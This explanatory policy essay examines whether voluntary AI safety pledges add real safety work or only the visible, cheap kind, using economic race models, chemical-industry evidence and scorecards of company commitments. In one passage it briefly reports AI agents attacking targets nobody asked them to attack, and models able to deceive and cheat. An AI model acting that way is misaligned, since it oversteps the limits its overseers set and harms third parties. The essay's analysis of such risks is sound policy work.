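The example also assumes that the two kinds of work don't affect each other, apart from competing for the budget. This is probably too pessimistic in some cases. A system built to satisfy an auditor, which records what models do inside the company, would also give researchers data on how those models behave unobserved. That would make hidden work cheaper, so the pledge might increase both kinds of work.

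Counts of safety papers can't show which of these is happening. The best evidence would be a record of who moved between safety teams after a company signed a pledge, but no frontier developer is known to publish one.

### The safety work that customers pay for

A developer would do some safety work without any pledge, because its customers want it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this mathematically.

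In Tsoy's model, one AI developer sells several competing businesses access to its AI. His example is travel agencies that use a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The agency can either train the chatbot further on its own data or pay the developer more for a safer model. These payments fund work such as reducing toxic language, stopping the model from giving advice it isn't qualified to give, and making it refuse to help with misconduct.

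Competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. The developer may spend too little, because it bears the full cost of making the model safer but has to bargain with each agency over the fee and gets only part of the benefit. Tsoy's formulas imply that the developer invests only about a quarter of what would be best for the industry if the agencies pay by subscription and do some training of their own, the developer captures half of the gains from each deal, and the usefulness of its safety data to the agencies grows with the square root of the amount of data.

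The model also shows how a pledge could add nothing to overall safety. The agencies aim for a total level of safety and provide whatever the developer doesn't. If they want 100 units and the developer supplies 40, they add 60. If the developer then promises to supply 60, they cut their contribution to 40, and the chatbots are as safe as before. The pledge raises overall safety only if it takes the developer past 100. A study of the developer's budget alone would count all 20 units as additional spending.

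Tsoy's argument is theoretical, and he has no data on what customers pay. He also leaves out catastrophic risks, an important omission here because a travel agency has little reason to pay for a model that refuses to help make a biological weapon. Almost all of the harm from an attack would fall on people with no connection to the agency.

The Accord looks mixed by this standard. Businesses would pay for a model that doesn't break into other people's computers, and no developer could sell one that regularly did. Few of them would pay for protection against biological and chemical weapons, which is uncontested but still costs money to provide. The sceptics' case is therefore weaker if they claim that pledges cover only what is good for business.

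### What happened in the chemical industry

Other industries have tried voluntary pledges for much longer. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and by the end of the decade the main US chemical trade association had launched a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt its codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution, running plants safely and preparing for emergencies. In its first decade the programme had no real penalties for members that ignored the codes.

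In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether the programme worked. US law requires factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals, so King and Lenox could compare several thousand plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then measured whether each plant released more or less than expected for its size and type of business. They did this for members and non-members, before and after the programme began.

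King and Lenox found that companies with dirtier plants were more likely to take part. Pollution fell across the industry during those years, but members did not improve faster than non-members, and in some estimates they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, since companies can join for the reputation and then do little.

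Members may have differed from non-members in other ways, and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), which followed plants from 1988 to 2001. They found that taking part in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside it, while pollution in the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year.

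But in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), the same two economists estimated that the programme cut the likelihood of accidents at members' plants by more than two thirds.

Together, these two results resemble the invented lab with the fixed budget, where one kind of safety work rises and another falls. The reason may be that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while legal pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If so, the programme worked where it helped companies do something that was already in their interest. This seems to fit better than the idea that companies favoured what outsiders could see, because the pollution figures were public too. Neither study shows that plants moved staff from one problem to the other, so this remains a guess.

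The parallel with AI has limits. Responsible Care covered many companies that few people had heard of, whereas reporters watch the Accord's six signatories every day. But AI lacks the kind of legally required measure of harm that researchers could compare across chemical companies. Without that measure, nobody would have known that Responsible Care's members were doing no better than other companies.

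### Why cheap work might come first

Defenders of pledges can reasonably reply to much of this criticism that companies ought to start with measures that are cheap and prevent a lot of harm. A pledge that gets every company to take those measures has achieved something.

The invented lab started with 9 units of each kind of work. At that point, another unit of visible work was worth 1 to society and another unit of hidden work was worth 3, so rewarding visible work was a mistake. If the lab had been doing almost no visible work, the first units would have been worth more than 3 each, and a pledge that rewarded them would have been right even with a fixed budget. A company with no proper safety testing before it signs may be in that position, but this is a less convincing description of Anthropic or OpenAI.

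Defenders also argue that a low baseline can rise, because once every company has an auditor, it is easier to argue about what the auditor should examine than it was to argue for having one. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) called the Accord in many ways a positive step toward a standard for self-regulation. The baseline has already moved a little, because the companies added deadlines to the Accord in December.

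The longer record is less encouraging. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledges, told Sanger that the people who drafted them knew voluntary promises would not be enough, which is why President Biden followed them with an executive order. President Trump then overrode the order. The Accord's terms on holding back dangerous models are weaker than those in the Seoul commitments of two years earlier. In the chemical industry, the baseline did rise when the trade association began to require certification by outside auditors in the 2000s, more than ten years after the programme began.

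## The case that safety pledges leave the race for speed untouched

Defenders and sceptics of pledges argue about what companies spend their safety budgets on. Another group thinks that safety researchers mainly need more time before the next, more capable model arrives, and that pledges about staff, tests or auditors don't provide it. A company can double its safety team and still leave the team less time if it also speeds up the rest of its research.

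No company wants to slow down alone, so people who hold this view usually want a rule that binds every competing developer at once.

### What the extra time would be for

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the best-known version of this argument from inside the industry in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough and that companies must improve their models more slowly so that prevention can keep up.

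Amodei's first reason was that AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors, which was speeding up progress. His second was that during the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of more capable agents could take over the internet.

The argument depends on researchers having something useful to do with the extra time. Amodei thinks calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models were too weak to show the behaviour that worries people now. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study what causes this behaviour and how to prevent it. He believes an extra year or two of this work, before models reach critical levels of ability, could greatly reduce the danger. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains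 why we must slow the pace* lists the work he has in mind: running operations more carefully, aligning models, understanding what happens inside them, and testing them.

The first step of Amodei's plan, the embedded evaluators that Anthropic had promised, doesn't slow AI development by itself. The later steps do limit speed, but they require agreement first among companies in democratic countries and then with authoritarian governments.

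Many people in the industry say that competition prevents them from slowing down alone. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development. The letter, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes intense competitive pressure on each company and country not to slow down unilaterally. Sam Altman told OpenAI staff that the company was open to slowing down but that he worried competitors wouldn't coordinate, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Devor's *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet ‘swarm’ threat*.

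These companies also have an interest in the answer. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it, and asked whether the industry should police itself at all. An agreed slowdown could well protect whoever is ahead, which is a reason to be careful about who designs the limit, but the companies could still be right about the competitive pressure.

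### Gan's model of the race

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, turned the argument into a mathematical model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). The model covers the period in which AI takes over AI research. This period begins when AI systems can do the engineering work of building new models and ends when they surpass human scientists in every field.

Three equal labs compete over an 18-month period. Each splits its computing power among serving customers, capability research (making models more powerful) and safety research. At full speed, a lab puts 50% into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers.

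More capable models are more dangerous, both to train and to run. Safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous. In Gan's calibration, a year of research at the 5% share cuts the danger by about 64%. A slower lab therefore knows more by the time it reaches each level of capability, but it also runs each dangerous model for longer. Gan's argument, like Amodei's, depends on the extra time being useful, because if labs learned nothing from safety research, slowing down would increase the risk in his calibration.

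A catastrophe at any of the three labs destroys the future profits of all of them. Otherwise, each lab keeps its ordinary business, and one also wins a commercial prize worth as much as the three ordinary businesses combined. A head start improves a lab's odds of winning the prize but doesn't guarantee it. A lab that is a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins 55% of the time, compared with a third when all three are level.

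Suppose a lab considers taking one more month. Gan adds up the monthly rates of catastrophe over the whole period to get a cumulative hazard, *H*. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), so the 75% risk he assumes for a full-speed race corresponds to an *H* of about 1.39.

If all three labs slowed, each month of delay would reduce *H* by about 0.083. A lab that slows alone achieves only a third of that reduction, because the danger from the other two remains, and its expected payoff rises by about 2.8%. But it loses 0.25% by waiting longer for its profits and another 2.5% because it is less likely to win the prize. The gains and losses are about equal, so the lab has no reason to slow down.

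If all three labs slow together, no lab's odds of winning the prize change. Each gives up only the 0.25% and gains about 8.3%. They would all be better off slowing further, until another month was worth only 0.25%. At that point they would be putting 0.06% of their computing power into capability research, the period would last 69 months, and the risk would be about 6%.

A promise to slow down would not hold, because each lab could gain by speeding up while the others kept their word. One lab setting an example doesn't help enough either. If one lab cuts its research to 0.06%, its rivals slow only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, and this drop is about 27% of the reduction that the common rule achieves.

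### Why more safety work leads to a faster race

Gan then raises the safety share at every lab and lets the labs choose their research share again. The table compares the results with three common rules on speed.

| | Safety share | Capability research share | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 5% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, more safety | 10% | 58.9% | 17 months* | 67.5% |
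| Racing, much more safety | 25% | 75% | 16 months* | 53.6% |
| Common rule, 10% research | 5% | 10% | 28 months* | 52% |
| Common rule, at most a year's delay | 5% | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, labs' joint best choice | 5% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

*Calculated from Gan's formula for arrival dates.

The labs speed up because extra safety work makes delay less valuable. With better safeguards, another month of caution removes less danger, while the prize for getting ahead is as large as before. The labs race faster until the danger of speeding up further once again balances the gain, or until they run out of computing power. At a 25% safety share they reach that limit, putting the remaining 75% into capability research and leaving nothing for customers.

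This offsets only part of the benefit. In a related experiment, Gan makes safety research more productive without changing its share. Interpolating roughly between those results suggests that a 25% safety share would have lowered the risk to about 46% if labs had kept research at 50%. The faster race cancels seven or eight percentage points of that drop of about 29.

The larger problem is that the labs were already going very fast. A common rule on speed would bring the risk down to 4.1% with a 25% safety share. The same kind of rule would bring it down to 5.8% with a safety share of only 5%, so nearly all of the reduction comes from slowing down.

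Gan applies these results to the White House Accord, which sets no limit on speed. In his model, the Accord's audits could lower risk by getting labs to do more safety research or to do it better. But a lab would gain as much from getting ahead as it did before, and writing the Accord's four layers into law would not change that. (He doesn't model the monitoring itself, so his results can't show how much harm a good auditor would catch.)

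Making the prize depend less on speed would help. If a head start brought no advantage, the labs would put only 0.33% of their computing power into capability research even without a common rule, and the risk would be 12%. If a lab still competed for the prize but had to bear all the danger from its own research, it would put in 3.1%, and the risk would be 33%. Gan also finds that labs would slow to the coordinated pace if each published every capability finding immediately, since no lab could then get ahead. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can also read what they publish.

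### How far to trust the numbers

Gan describes his figures as an illustrative scenario. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan assumed many of the other inputs. He also assumed that competition leads labs to put half of their computing power into capability research, then worked out how strongly the prize would have to reward speed to produce that result.

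The results change a good deal when the danger is smaller. If the risk at full speed is 25%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a drop of 21 percentage points instead of 69. The prize for speed also explains less of the gap, 69% or 20% depending on the order in which Gan removes the causes of the race, compared with 91% or 39% in the main case. Below a risk of about 12%, the calibration no longer works, because the labs would put more than half of their computing power into research even with no prize for speed. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates below that threshold, at 5% to 10%, though Gan argues that the risk in a full-speed race should be higher than these general estimates.

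For judging pledges, the weakest part of Gan's model is probably its treatment of safety work. Gan imposes a safety share on every lab because customers bring in no revenue in his model, so a lab free to choose its own share would move the computing power that serves customers into safety research. The lack of revenue also means that labs can give up all their customers to race faster. A real company would go bankrupt long before that, so the offset might be smaller in practice.

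In Gan's model, all safety work also adds to a single stock of knowledge. An hour spent on a report for an auditor counts as much as an hour spent looking for deception in an unreleased AI system, so the model doesn't cover the choice between visible and hidden work. It also assumes strongly diminishing returns. A fivefold increase in the safety share makes labs learn only about 1.6 times as fast, because half of the learning at the 5% share needs no dedicated computing power and the rest grows with the square root of the share. If a bigger budget could fund a lot of neglected work, raising the safety share might do far more good than Gan's figures suggest.

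### When two companies can keep to a slower pace

In Gan's model, each lab chooses its research share once and keeps it, so it can't reward a rival for slowing down or punish one for breaking away. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two companies that can see each other's progress and respond to it.

Each of the two companies can choose any speed from zero to a maximum, while safety research advances at a fixed rate below that maximum. A disaster that ends both companies' profits is possible only if the leading company's abilities exceed what safety research can handle. A company earns more as its own models improve and less as its rival's models improve.

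The companies can pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety research allows. If either goes faster, the other races too, and they never return to the slower pace. This threat can keep both companies pacing without any outside rule, provided that each would earn more from pacing forever than from racing forever.

Whether safety pledges leave the race for speed untouched depends on how dangerous racing is. Here *g* is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the maximum, α is the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profits, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. In the simplest version, the danger has a constant rate, λ, whenever a company's models are ahead of safety research.

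- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the companies can't sustain a slower pace.
- If λ lies between that value and (1 − *g*)α, they may either pace or race.
- If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, they can sustain a slower pace, and racing regardless of the danger is no longer an equilibrium.

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. A danger of 0.9 falls between them, where the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. If the companies start level, both would prefer to pace, but slowing down isn't worthwhile against a rival that will race no matter what. A public pledge might help here if it led each company to expect restraint from the other.

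Faster safety research also makes a slower pace easier to sustain, because companies give up less growth while they wait for it. If *g* rises to 0.75, the cutoffs fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and a danger of 0.9 is now high enough to rule out unconditional racing. In Gan's model, by contrast, better safety research made the labs race faster. So a pledge that sped up safety research might encourage the race or help to end it, depending largely on whether companies can see and respond to one another's restraint.

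Tan (2026) is more pessimistic in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In his model, the catastrophe hurts both competitors equally, whichever of them causes it, and the winner takes nearly everything. Waiting doesn't protect a company because its rival will go ahead anyway, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect when companies launch. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival won't stop, which Fudenberg and Koh leave open.

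At least one leading developer, quoted in Lawfare, has said it expects to slow down or pause temporarily if others near the frontier verifiably do the same. A company gives up nothing by saying this, but the statement describes the kind of conditional strategy that could sustain a slower pace.

The condition that others slow down *verifiably* is hard to meet, because companies can hide their progress. In an extension of their model, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a company sees its rival's improvements only when the rival releases them. The longer the delay before release, the bigger the lead a cheating company can build before anyone responds. When racing is only moderately dangerous, companies can sustain a slower pace provided the delay is short enough.

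Responding to Amodei, Elon Musk suggested that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could choose not to release new capabilities, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding models would protect the public from their misuse, but it would also lengthen the period in which rivals can't tell how far ahead a company is.

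Outsiders also can't easily measure progress inside a company. The New Indian Express article *Who gets to set AI's speed?* notes that a data centre where an AI is training its own successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes. The article compares this with the 1963 nuclear test ban, which left out underground tests because other countries couldn't detect them from a distance.

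### What pledges could still contribute

A defender of pledges could accept all of Gan's numbers but reject the conclusion that safety effort is a poor substitute for a speed limit. The fall from 75% to 53.6% means about 21 fewer catastrophes in every 100 such races. According to Gan's figures, that is nearly as good as the result of a common rule limiting capability research to 10% of computing power, which would delay the end of the period by about ten months.

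The 4.1% is a demanding standard by comparison, since it comes from a rule that almost stops capability research for years. Some politicians would go that far. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. But in a follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. He proposed, among other things, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before companies could use a much more capable model to build its successors.

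The defender's argument requires companies to make very large pledges. Even OpenAI's 2023 promise of 20% was less than the 25% in Gan's example. A pledge that raised the safety share from 5% to 10% would lower the risk in Gan's model from 75% to 67.5%.

Pledges might matter more for the checks they create. A speed limit is of little use if nobody can tell whether a company obeys it, and Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key to verifying compliance. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that he also wants companies to set standards voluntarily while legislators work on laws. Fudenberg and Koh's results partly support the use of evaluators. An evaluator who can see unreleased models, and tell rivals enough about them, shortens the time in which a company can cheat unnoticed.

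In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan make a similar case for preparing now. They warn that slower progress could delay new medicines and other benefits, so they favour steps that would do little harm if the risks proved exaggerated. Building the means to verify a limit lets governments decide later whether they need one.

The checks now being built may not be the right ones. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomed the evaluators but wrote that companies were not giving them the full access an employee has, partly to protect trade secrets. An auditor under the Accord could also thoroughly inspect safety controls without learning how much computing power goes into capability research, the amount that Gan's common rule would limit.

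## Which pledges companies carried out

If pledges tend to result in cheap work, companies should carry out their cheap pledges more often than their expensive ones. The 2023 White House commitments are the best test of this, because they cover eight quite different kinds of work and most of the leading US developers signed them. Because the companies did not publish budgets, the comparison relies on what they disclosed and on rough judgments of cost.

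### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies that had signed by the end of 2024, including Apple, which joined the first 15 that July. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators that use the commitments' own wording. A company earned a point if its own public documents, not leaks or press reports, showed by the end of 2024 that it had done what the indicator describes.

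Two team members independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed about three-quarters of the time, and the full team settled the rest. They disagreed partly because the commitments are vague about what counts as keeping them.

Wang and colleagues found that the average company scored 53.3%, though the abstracts of different versions of the paper give figures from 52% to 54%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 76.7%. Apple came last with 13.3%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

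The seven companies that signed first scored 69% on average, compared with 44.6% for the eight that signed two months later. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were already closer to the first group's ordinary business. If so, a high score is weak evidence of additional spending. In a few cases, the work clearly came before the pledge. Meta's points for climate research and AI training courses are based on documents from 2022, and Salesforce's point for protecting children is based on one from 2019.

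### Cost, visibility and the ranking

The table ranks the eight commitments by average score. The cost and visibility entries are judgments based on what a company has to do to earn the points. They are not from the study, and some are debatable.

| Commitment | Average score | Likely cost | Visibility to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and tracing AI-made images and sound | 92% | Low to moderate; nothing for companies whose models produce only text | High |
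| Public reporting on models | 64% | Low for abilities, higher for tests of dangerous ones | High |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | As low or high as the company likes | High for papers, low for a team's authority |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% | Low for joining a forum, higher for opening models to a government | Membership is public, but what members share is not |
| Red-teaming | 35% | High if it covers every listed danger | Low unless the company publishes results |
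| AI for society's problems | 35% | As low or high as the company likes | High |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | Low | High |
| Model weight security | 17% | High, apart from limits on staff access | Low |

The top and bottom of the table fit the sceptics' view. Watermarking, at the top, is visible and fairly cheap, while securing weights against serious attackers, at the bottom, is expensive and hidden. The 92% for watermarking overstates how well companies did, because half of them had no flagship model that makes images or sound and mostly got the points automatically. But the other half still averaged about 84%, which is higher than the score for any other commitment.

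Model weight security averaged 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. (These figures count Palantir as a zero. In their detailed results, Wang and colleagues give Palantir full marks by default because it doesn't build frontier models, which raises the average to 23%.)

Cost and secrecy explain the middle of the table less well. A reward programme for people who report flaws costs little next to a secure data centre, and it is hard to run in secret because people are unlikely to claim a reward they haven't heard of. Yet eight companies scored zero for this. A better explanation may be that the work is contested, because it invites strangers to find embarrassing faults. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research that found companies' policies discourage outside testers, who may fear legal action.

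The low score for using AI on society's problems is also hard for the sceptics to explain, because companies like to publicise such work. The low score is partly due to strict scoring. For example, Amazon got no credit for selling AI services to drug developers, because that was ordinary business. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI.

### Easier and harder parts of the same promise

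Comparing two parts of one commitment is probably a better test than comparing whole commitments, because the subject stays roughly the same. In the commitment on societal risks, companies promised both to advance AI safety research and to empower their trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with misuse of a product. Twelve of the 16 companies earned the point for research, but only Google and Inflection earned the point for empowering teams.

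The research point was easy to earn. Apple earned it by publishing papers, Nvidia by releasing a software toolkit and OpenAI by writing its Preparedness Framework. To earn the other point, a company had to identify a trust and safety team and show that the team had adequate resources or real authority. Google's team reviews products before launch, and Inflection's can block malicious users. Unlike a published paper, a team with power over launches might delay a product.

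Still, the gap between 12 and two probably exaggerates the difference in effort. The second point required much more evidence, and the team's name also mattered. OpenAI had set up a Safety and Security Committee but did not get the point, because Wang and colleagues found no relevant mention of a trust and safety team.

All 16 companies met the commitment to join a forum for sharing safety practices, because membership in a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute counted. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had a lasting arrangement to share non-public information with the government, under which the institute could test their models.

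All 16 companies described what their models could do, which helps sell the models. Five earned the point for reporting safety evaluations. Cohere, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia had published some safety results but did not earn it because they reported none on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Those tests need scarce experts, and the results can be awkward to publish.

Red-teaming is perhaps the clearest example of companies meeting a promise with little effort. Eight companies earned the point for using outside red-teamers, but four of them (Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI) earned it just by taking part in one public event, the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every danger the White House had listed.

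These comparisons support the sceptics better than the overall ranking does. Companies often did the part of a promise that met its wording at little cost. But the comparisons don't show whether companies held back from the rest because of the cost or because they risked embarrassment or exposing trade secrets. Those risks may be a bigger obstacle than cost to opening a model to government testers.

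### When security work is secret

The main objection to the study is that a score of zero shows only that a company disclosed nothing. This matters most for model weight security, because a company that protects its weights well has good reason to keep its methods secret from thieves. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything.

Wang and colleagues accept that companies may have kept promises without saying so, and that full openness about security would be dangerous. They respond that for each of the three security points, at least one company disclosed enough to earn it, so the others could probably say more without helping an attacker. They also argue that companies that made public promises and say they support transparency should expect the public to judge them on what they disclose.

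This is a good argument for more disclosure, but it doesn't show that the silent companies spent nothing. The detailed scores also partly support the objection. If cost explained the scores, more companies should have earned the point for limiting staff access, which is cheap, than the point for broader protection of the weights. Excluding Palantir, three companies earned the point for limiting staff access and four earned the point for broader protection.

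Small differences in wording also affected scores. Anthropic got credit for two-person controls meant to protect its weights but not for access limits, because its policy didn't specifically say that those limits covered weights. Meta and Stability AI had less to protect after release, because they let anyone download the weights of the flagship models that the study scored.

The 17% figure is therefore poor evidence about spending, even though it is the study's most striking result. The zeros for reward programmes are better evidence, because secrecy is much less likely to explain them.

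### The elections accord

A second pledge is a useful comparison because companies agreed to report on their own progress, which takes very little effort. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, twenty-seven AI companies and social media platforms signed an accord on deceptive AI content in elections. Their eight commitments included labeling AI-generated content, assessing their models for election risks, educating the public and being open about what they were doing.

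The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, reviewed the results a year later. The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) draws on three occasions when companies could report:

- Senator Mark Warner, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to them in May 2024, and 85% gave him some information.
- The accord's own website invited updates for September 2024, and fewer than half sent one.
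- The Brennan Center asked all 27 companies for more information that December, and 12 responded.

Across the three, companies covered about two thirds of the eight commitments on average. Six companies responded every time, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok.

This silence probably had more to do with who was asking, and when, than with cost, since a large company can easily afford to answer a letter. Warner was a powerful senator writing before the US election, while the Brennan Center wrote after it. The Brennan Center also wrote at an inconvenient time. An email to Amazon that it published (Brennan Center, 2025) is dated 18 December and asks for a statement before 16 January. The email also asked about the White House commitments, so Amazon had two sets of promises to account for over the holidays.

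In *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), the Brennan Center took companies' statements as true and rated how complete and specific they were, so the review can't show how much election work the companies did. Companies that had filed no report on that occasion received 65.5% of the "not met" ratings. Google received a partial rating on its promise to educate the public for a vague website update, and a full rating on the same promise for a letter to Warner that mentioned €25 million for media literacy.

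Six months after the signing, the experts quoted in CyberScoop's *Tech giants reveal plans to combat AI-fueled election antics* had given a similarly mixed verdict. In the letters to Warner it describes, companies reported progress on identifying and labelling AI-generated content, the same kind of work that scored highest in the White House study. This work has continued, and OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* previews a public tool that uses watermarks and attached data to check whether an image came from OpenAI.

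Regular reporting has been harder to establish. In June 2026, Verified Voting's *Open Letter re AI Elections* (2026) still asked companies to publish periodic transparency reports and to commit to the accord for future elections.

### The 2026 grades

The White House study stops at the end of 2024, but the *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI.

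Institute staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, mostly from public documents, and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each covering the domains they knew. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
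|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

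The grades are highest for information sharing and lowest for existential safety, which covers plans and research for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. On the index's grade-point scale, where an A is worth 4, the average is about 1.6 for information sharing and 0.4 for existential safety. This gap fits the claim that companies favour work that outsiders can see. But nobody yet knows how to control such systems, so a company could spend heavily on the problem and still get a D.

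These are expert judgments, and the institute's own aims influence what the experts consider. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, and another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. The panel includes the head of an advocacy group as well as academics.

Disclosure also affects these grades, as it did the White House scores. The five companies that answered the survey have the five highest overall grades. They may take safety more seriously than the others, or they may have given the graders more information to credit. The Future of Life Institute also acknowledges that it can't assess what companies invest in protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it. Wang and colleagues had wanted companies to fill this gap in disclosure, but it remained 18 months later.

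The index doesn't grade the Seoul commitments of 2024 separately, because it treats them as one of ten indicators under information sharing. But its findings on safety frameworks show how far companies kept their Seoul promise to publish one by February 2025. Of the nine companies in the index, seven signed at Seoul. Five of those have published frameworks (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI). Z.ai, which signed as Zhipu AI, had published none, and the institute was still urging Mistral to publish a full one about 16 months after the deadline.

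Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek didn't sign the pledge, and neither has a full framework. Most of the companies that signed seem to have carried it out, but the pledge may have prompted only Meta's and xAI's first frameworks, since the other three companies already had theirs. Companies also published fuller versions as legal deadlines in the US and EU approached, so the law may also have been a reason for those.

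Writing a framework costs a company much less than following it, since the Seoul commitments included holding back any model that stayed too dangerous. The institute found that even the fuller frameworks sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides, and that several leading companies had weakened their promises to pause. At xAI, it found no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a decision about release. xAI had therefore written the framework it promised, but had no visible way of keeping its promise to hold back a dangerous model.

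## Where safety research effort goes

Published papers are one of the few records of safety work that outsiders can sort by topic. If companies favour work that is cheap or useful to the business, their papers should be concentrated in those topics. Paper counts also include years before the 2023 pledges, so they partly reflect what companies chose to study before making any commitments.

### What the companies published

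*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) counted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It covered technical research on building AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accident. A paper counted if it appeared on a company's website or if its first author worked there. The study sorted the papers into 11 topics, two of which had no papers.

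| Topic | What researchers do | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Train models on people's judgments of their answers | 31 | 39% |
| Interpretability | Work out what the calculations inside a model mean | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | Keep models reliable when inputs are unusual or hostile | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | Test models for dangerous abilities or tendencies | 9 | 11% |
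| Power-seeking | Measure and reduce models' tendency to gain resources or control | 3 | 4% |
| Honesty | Detect and prevent misleading answers | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | Look for kinds of AI that are easier to prove safe | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Build models that misbehave on purpose, in order to study them | 1 | 1% |
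| Multi-agent safety | Prevent harm from AI systems interacting with one another | 0 | 0% |
| Control | Limit the damage a model can do even if it works against its developer | 0 | 0% |

Human feedback and interpretability account for more than 60% of the papers. But a paper can take one person a month or a large team a year, so their share of the effort may be different.

The companies may have worked on a topic even if the search found no papers on it. DeepMind, for example, had a team studying how AI agents interact and had published tests of how well they cooperate. The search missed this work, in some cases because the first author worked elsewhere or the title lacked the right keywords.

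The study also missed other papers. In a comment on Stein-Perlman's short post about it (2024, *IAPS*), DeepMind researcher Arthur Conmy wrote that the count left out about half of his company's interpretability output. He also thought it defined human feedback very broadly. He listed seven missing papers and posts, which together would raise interpretability's share to 30% and lower human feedback's to 36%. One of the study's authors replied that adding them by hand would be unfair to the other companies. Adding them would not change the order of the topics, but the gap between the top two depends a good deal on which sources were searched.

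### Reputation, regulation and usefulness

Companies keep some safety research secret, so Delaney and colleagues also asked what a company could gain from researching each topic. They considered three incentives: safety work can improve a company's reputation with customers and recruits, help it comply with regulation, or make its models more useful.

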